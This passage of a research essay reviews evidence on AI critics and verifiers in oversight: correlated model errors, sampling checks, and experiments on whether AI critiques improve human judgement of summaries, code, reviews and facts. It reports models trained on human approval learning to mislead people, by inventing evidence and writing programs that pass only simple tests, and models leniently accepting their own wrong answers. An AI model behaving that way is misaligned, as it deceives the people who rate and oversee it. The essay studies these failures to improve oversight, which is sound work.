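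Experts don't need to check many objections. If they examine 300 randomly chosen objections that the meta-verifier accepted and find 15 false, the false share of all accepted objections is probably between 3% and 8%, whether the critic has written ten thousand objections or ten million. The experts should also examine some rejected objections, or they won't notice when the meta-verifier rejects true ones. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), which concerns software that maps the arguments in a text, similarly proposes that programs check everything for consistency and people check a small sample for correctness. Experts disagree about which objections are false often enough that more than one expert should read each objection in the sample.

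**Different model families.** A checker is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the critic. Suppose two models each wrongly accept 20% of false objections. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false objections will pass both. If the second model accepts 60% of the false objections that the first accepts, 12% will pass both.

Shared mistakes are common. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images and found that a model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The models couldn't see who had written each answer, and the effect remained after controlling for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to assess its own proof in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. They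 reduced this problem by basing 24% of the model's reward on an honest self-assessment, which the meta-verifier also checked.

Using a model from another company should help, but perhaps less each year as models become more accurate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or an architecture, and also when they are individually more accurate. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier draft of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. The mistake had survived human review and twelve rounds of AI review by models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

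Directly rewarding models for agreeing with each other is especially risky. Rahman and colleagues rewarded a model for giving the same answer as most of its 16 attempts. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, but after 150 training steps the model had learned to give identical wrong answers.

Some objections can be tested without asking a model. Running `n_lists(0)` shows that it doesn't crash, and RLAC's validator also checked its critic's claims about programs by running code. A counterexample to a theorem is often as easy to check. A developer could give more reward to objections that come with such a test, but the critic might then neglect serious faults that no program can demonstrate, such as bias in a clinical trial.

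Formal proof checkers such as Lean go further, because they check every step of a proof written in their own language. But *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that if a language model translates the problem into that language, the translation still determines what the statement means and which cases it covers. If the model translated the flawed proof about n² + n as a theorem about even numbers only, Lean would accept it. Someone would still have to compare the theorem with the original claim to notice that the odd numbers were missing.

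## Do critiques help people judge better?

A critic's objections can be true and still not help the reader. The reader may have already noticed the flaws, may dismiss the objections, or may accept them along with several false ones. To find out whether critiques help, researchers have to compare what people decide with and without them.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

OpenAI ran the first large experiment of this kind. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries that each covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. One summary, for example, placed a story in a medieval kingdom and was criticised for leaving out that the kingdom was in a video game.

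People then listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight objections written by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had hidden a flaw in them.

People with the model's help listed about 50% more objections. The largest increase was in minor ones, so a simple count could have rewarded nitpicking. For the deliberately misleading summaries, Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the person who had planted the flaw to check whether others had found it, and to judge whether each of their objections was valid:

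| | Alone | With the model's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid objections per summary | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The last row follows from the two above it. People raised more objections with almost the same precision, so they also raised more invalid ones.

People working alone found something wrong with 54% of the model's summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. With critiques to help, they found something wrong with 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. Nobody knew what ratings the summaries deserved, so the lower ratings could have been more accurate or just harsher.

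### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether their model could point out all the flaws it detected. They had it write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person judged how serious the valid criticisms were, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaws.

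On summaries, the second method, choosing by critique, did worse than the first, and the gap was about the same for large and small models. If critiques conveyed everything the model had detected, the second method should have done at least as well. So the model could sometimes detect that a summary was poor without giving a person a good reason. On addition problems and a reading test, however, the second method did better.

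Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected a writing style common in poor summaries without finding any particular fault, so the gap doesn't prove that it had specific objections it left out. A person can't check a judgment based only on such a cue, and a critic rewarded only for its verdict may invent an objection to support it.

### Contractors with CriticGPT's drafts

In OpenAI's later work on code, contractors wrote reviews on a form pre-filled with CriticGPT's critique. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. McAleese and colleagues found that these reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those by contractors working alone, and contained fewer nitpicks and false objections than CriticGPT's critiques. According to OpenAI, a second contractor preferred the assisted review to an unassisted one more than 60% of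 the time.

But the assisted reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's critiques. The contractors contributed mainly by removing bad objections, and some still remained. OpenAI acknowledges that contractors sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem that CriticGPT had invented.

The experiment on "flawless" ChatGPT answers comes closer to testing judgement. Second contractors substantially lowered 24% of the ratings when they saw a critique and 6% when they didn't, but CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. That selection alone could explain the difference. Suppose CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, including every one that an unaided contractor would have marked down. Unaided contractors would then also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers. CriticGPT would have been good at choosing answers to recheck, but its critiques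 would not have improved the contractors' judgement.

A cleaner test would use only flagged answers and show the critique to a randomly chosen group of contractors. It would also need an independent check of each answer, because a contractor who lowers a rating may have believed a false objection.

McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would compare models trained on ratings made with a critic to models trained on ratings made without one. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They note that this assumption could fail if the critic consistently biases the ratings.

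### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

The largest randomised trial, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), tested AI feedback on peer reviews. A system built from Claude Sonnet 3.5 read each review alongside the paper and looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately suggested changes, which the reviewer could ignore.

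The trial covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half the reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews needed no changes, according to the system, and its suggestions for another 829 failed automatic quality checks.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback. In the control group, they revised 9.4% an hour or more after submission. Some reviews selected for feedback never got any, but even if none of those were revised, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22%. So the feedback caused many reviewers to make changes. A language model estimated that they adopted 12,222 suggestions, about 18% of the total.

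It is less clear that the reviews became better. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues picked these pairs from cases where reviewers had adopted most of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and the experiment at NeurIPS 2022 showed that people prefer longer reviews even when the extra words add nothing.

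In the discussion that followed, authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been in the selected group, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. The average change in scores before the authors replied did not differ significantly between the groups. Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, compared with 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

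The trial provides little evidence about whether AI can correct false objections. The system had to be certain of a misunderstanding and quote the passage that proved it, so it rarely reported one. In one case, a reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, and the system pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. This corrected the mistake but asked the authors for an extra experiment, and nobody checked whether the paper needed it.

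### Looking only where the AI points

A critique can also make its reader search less. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review short programs containing planted faults. The developers worked alone, with a review by ChatGPT, or with a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote the complete review and ChatGPT only reworded it, but the developers believed an AI had written it too.

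Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Its reviews listed an average of 42% of the planted faults. Developers reported a median of 50% of the faults, whether they started from those reviews or worked alone.

If the developers with ChatGPT's review had searched as thoroughly as those without it, and the two had found different faults by chance, we would expect them to report about

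1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 71%

ChatGPT may have mostly found the faults that people find anyway, which would explain some of the shortfall. But the developers also seem to have searched less. Those working alone commented on 484 different lines of code between them, while those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371, mostly lines that ChatGPT had already pointed out. The developers with the review raised more minor issues than those working alone, but didn't raise a larger number of serious ones.

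Relying on a critic is particularly dangerous when it finds nothing. ChatGPT reviewed a Python stopwatch program with four planted faults and reported no issues. A developer who relied on that review would have missed all four.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. Developers spent an average of 42 minutes reviewing code without one, 56 with ChatGPT's and 57 with the complete one, though the differences weren't statistically significant. They still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Similarly, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

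Tufano and colleagues collected only 24 reviews per condition and used GPT-4, which is now old. A newer critic would miss fewer faults, but people might also trust it more and search even less for the faults it misses.

### Convincing mistakes

Training can make wrong work more persuasive. In an early demonstration, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. The researchers had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests on a program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest.

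After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. When one of the rewards was used to train question answering, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of incorrect programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to pick out or invent evidence for their answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The programs also became less readable.

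The people had only three minutes per answer and ten per program, so they might have caught more errors with extra time. The models also wrote the answers and programs rather than critiques of them. But training a critic on human approval would also reward it for sounding convincing.

### Right and wrong advice, measured separately

An average can hide harm, because people may gain from correct advice and lose from incorrect advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects separately. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, some with help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers varied what people saw, from search results alone to the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence.

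The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure, and it was right on about 60% of them. When it was right, people working alone judged 71.3% of the sentences correctly, while those who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict judged 86% correctly. When it was wrong, people who saw its output did significantly worse than people working alone. The two effects largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't improve significantly.

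In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. They found no harm where it was wrong; accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

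The difference may be partly because people working alone answered only 28.4% of these questions correctly, so there were few correct judgements that bad advice could change. Seeing two answers may also have made people less likely to defer to either one. Even with help, people answered only 38.3% correctly, barely above the 37.7% GPT-5-mini scored alone.

People can still be misled by an AI's advice after checking it. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. The research made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and may have looked mainly for evidence that agreed with it.

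In another of their experiments, some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. Jain and colleagues also showed people opposing arguments, which neither helped them when the fact-checker was right nor harmed them when it was wrong.

These experiments are about answers to questions, not critiques of programs or papers. They are still the closest evidence on how false objections affect readers, because none of the experiments on summaries, code or conference reviews deliberately gave people objections known to be false.

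### How a critic with high recall can lower accuracy

Suppose someone has to accept or reject 100 programs, 20 flawed and 80 sound. Working alone, this person rejects 12 of the flawed programs and 4 of the sound ones, and so makes 12 + 76 = 88 correct decisions.

A critic now reads the programs first. It finds the real flaw in 18 of the 20 flawed programs, a recall of 90%, but also makes a false objection to 24 of the 80 sound ones. The person believes every true objection and rejects a program only if they believe an objection to it. The result depends on how many of the false objections they believe:

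| | Flawed programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| Believes no false objections | 18 | 0 | 98 |
| Believes 25% | 18 | 6 | 92 |
| Believes 50% | 18 | 12 | 86 |
| Believes 75% | 18 | 18 | 80 |
| Believes all | 18 | 24 | 74 |

The critic finds 50% more flaws than the person does, yet it lowers accuracy if the person believes more than 42% of its false objections. That limit falls when flaws are rarer. If only 10 of the 100 programs are flawed and the person's and critic's abilities stay the same, the limit is 28%.

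Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one may be worse than the other. Suppose that accepting a flawed program is five times as bad as rejecting a sound one. In the original example, the weighted total of the person's mistakes is 8 × 5 + 4 = 44 when working alone and 2 × 5 + 24 = 34 with the critic, even if the person believes every false objection. This critic would be worth having for security checks, but an editor who doesn't want to reject good papers might be better off without it.

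### Showing evidence before a verdict

Jain and colleagues avoided the trade-off by showing some people only the fact-checker's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the fact-checker was right, these people judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5%, so there was no sign of harm.

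A code critic could similarly show an input and the program's output before calling the result a bug, but objections that something is missing would still be hard to check.

People could also make their own judgement before seeing the critique. Tufano and colleagues recommend this order for code review, although it won't save time. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to rely too heavily on AI. The ICLR trial followed this order, but the contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its draft.

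Judging the work before reading a critique matters even more when several people review it. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small test in which four people rated a paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ICLR reviewers gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they all relied on the same critique. If that critique is wrong, averaging their ratings won't remove the error.

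The person and the AI also have to judge better together than either does alone. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Jain and colleagues avoided this by dividing the work. They accepted the AI fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen its evidence. This method was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

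The best form of help can change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pool of workers, who had become better at the task. This time, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall than when they worked alone.
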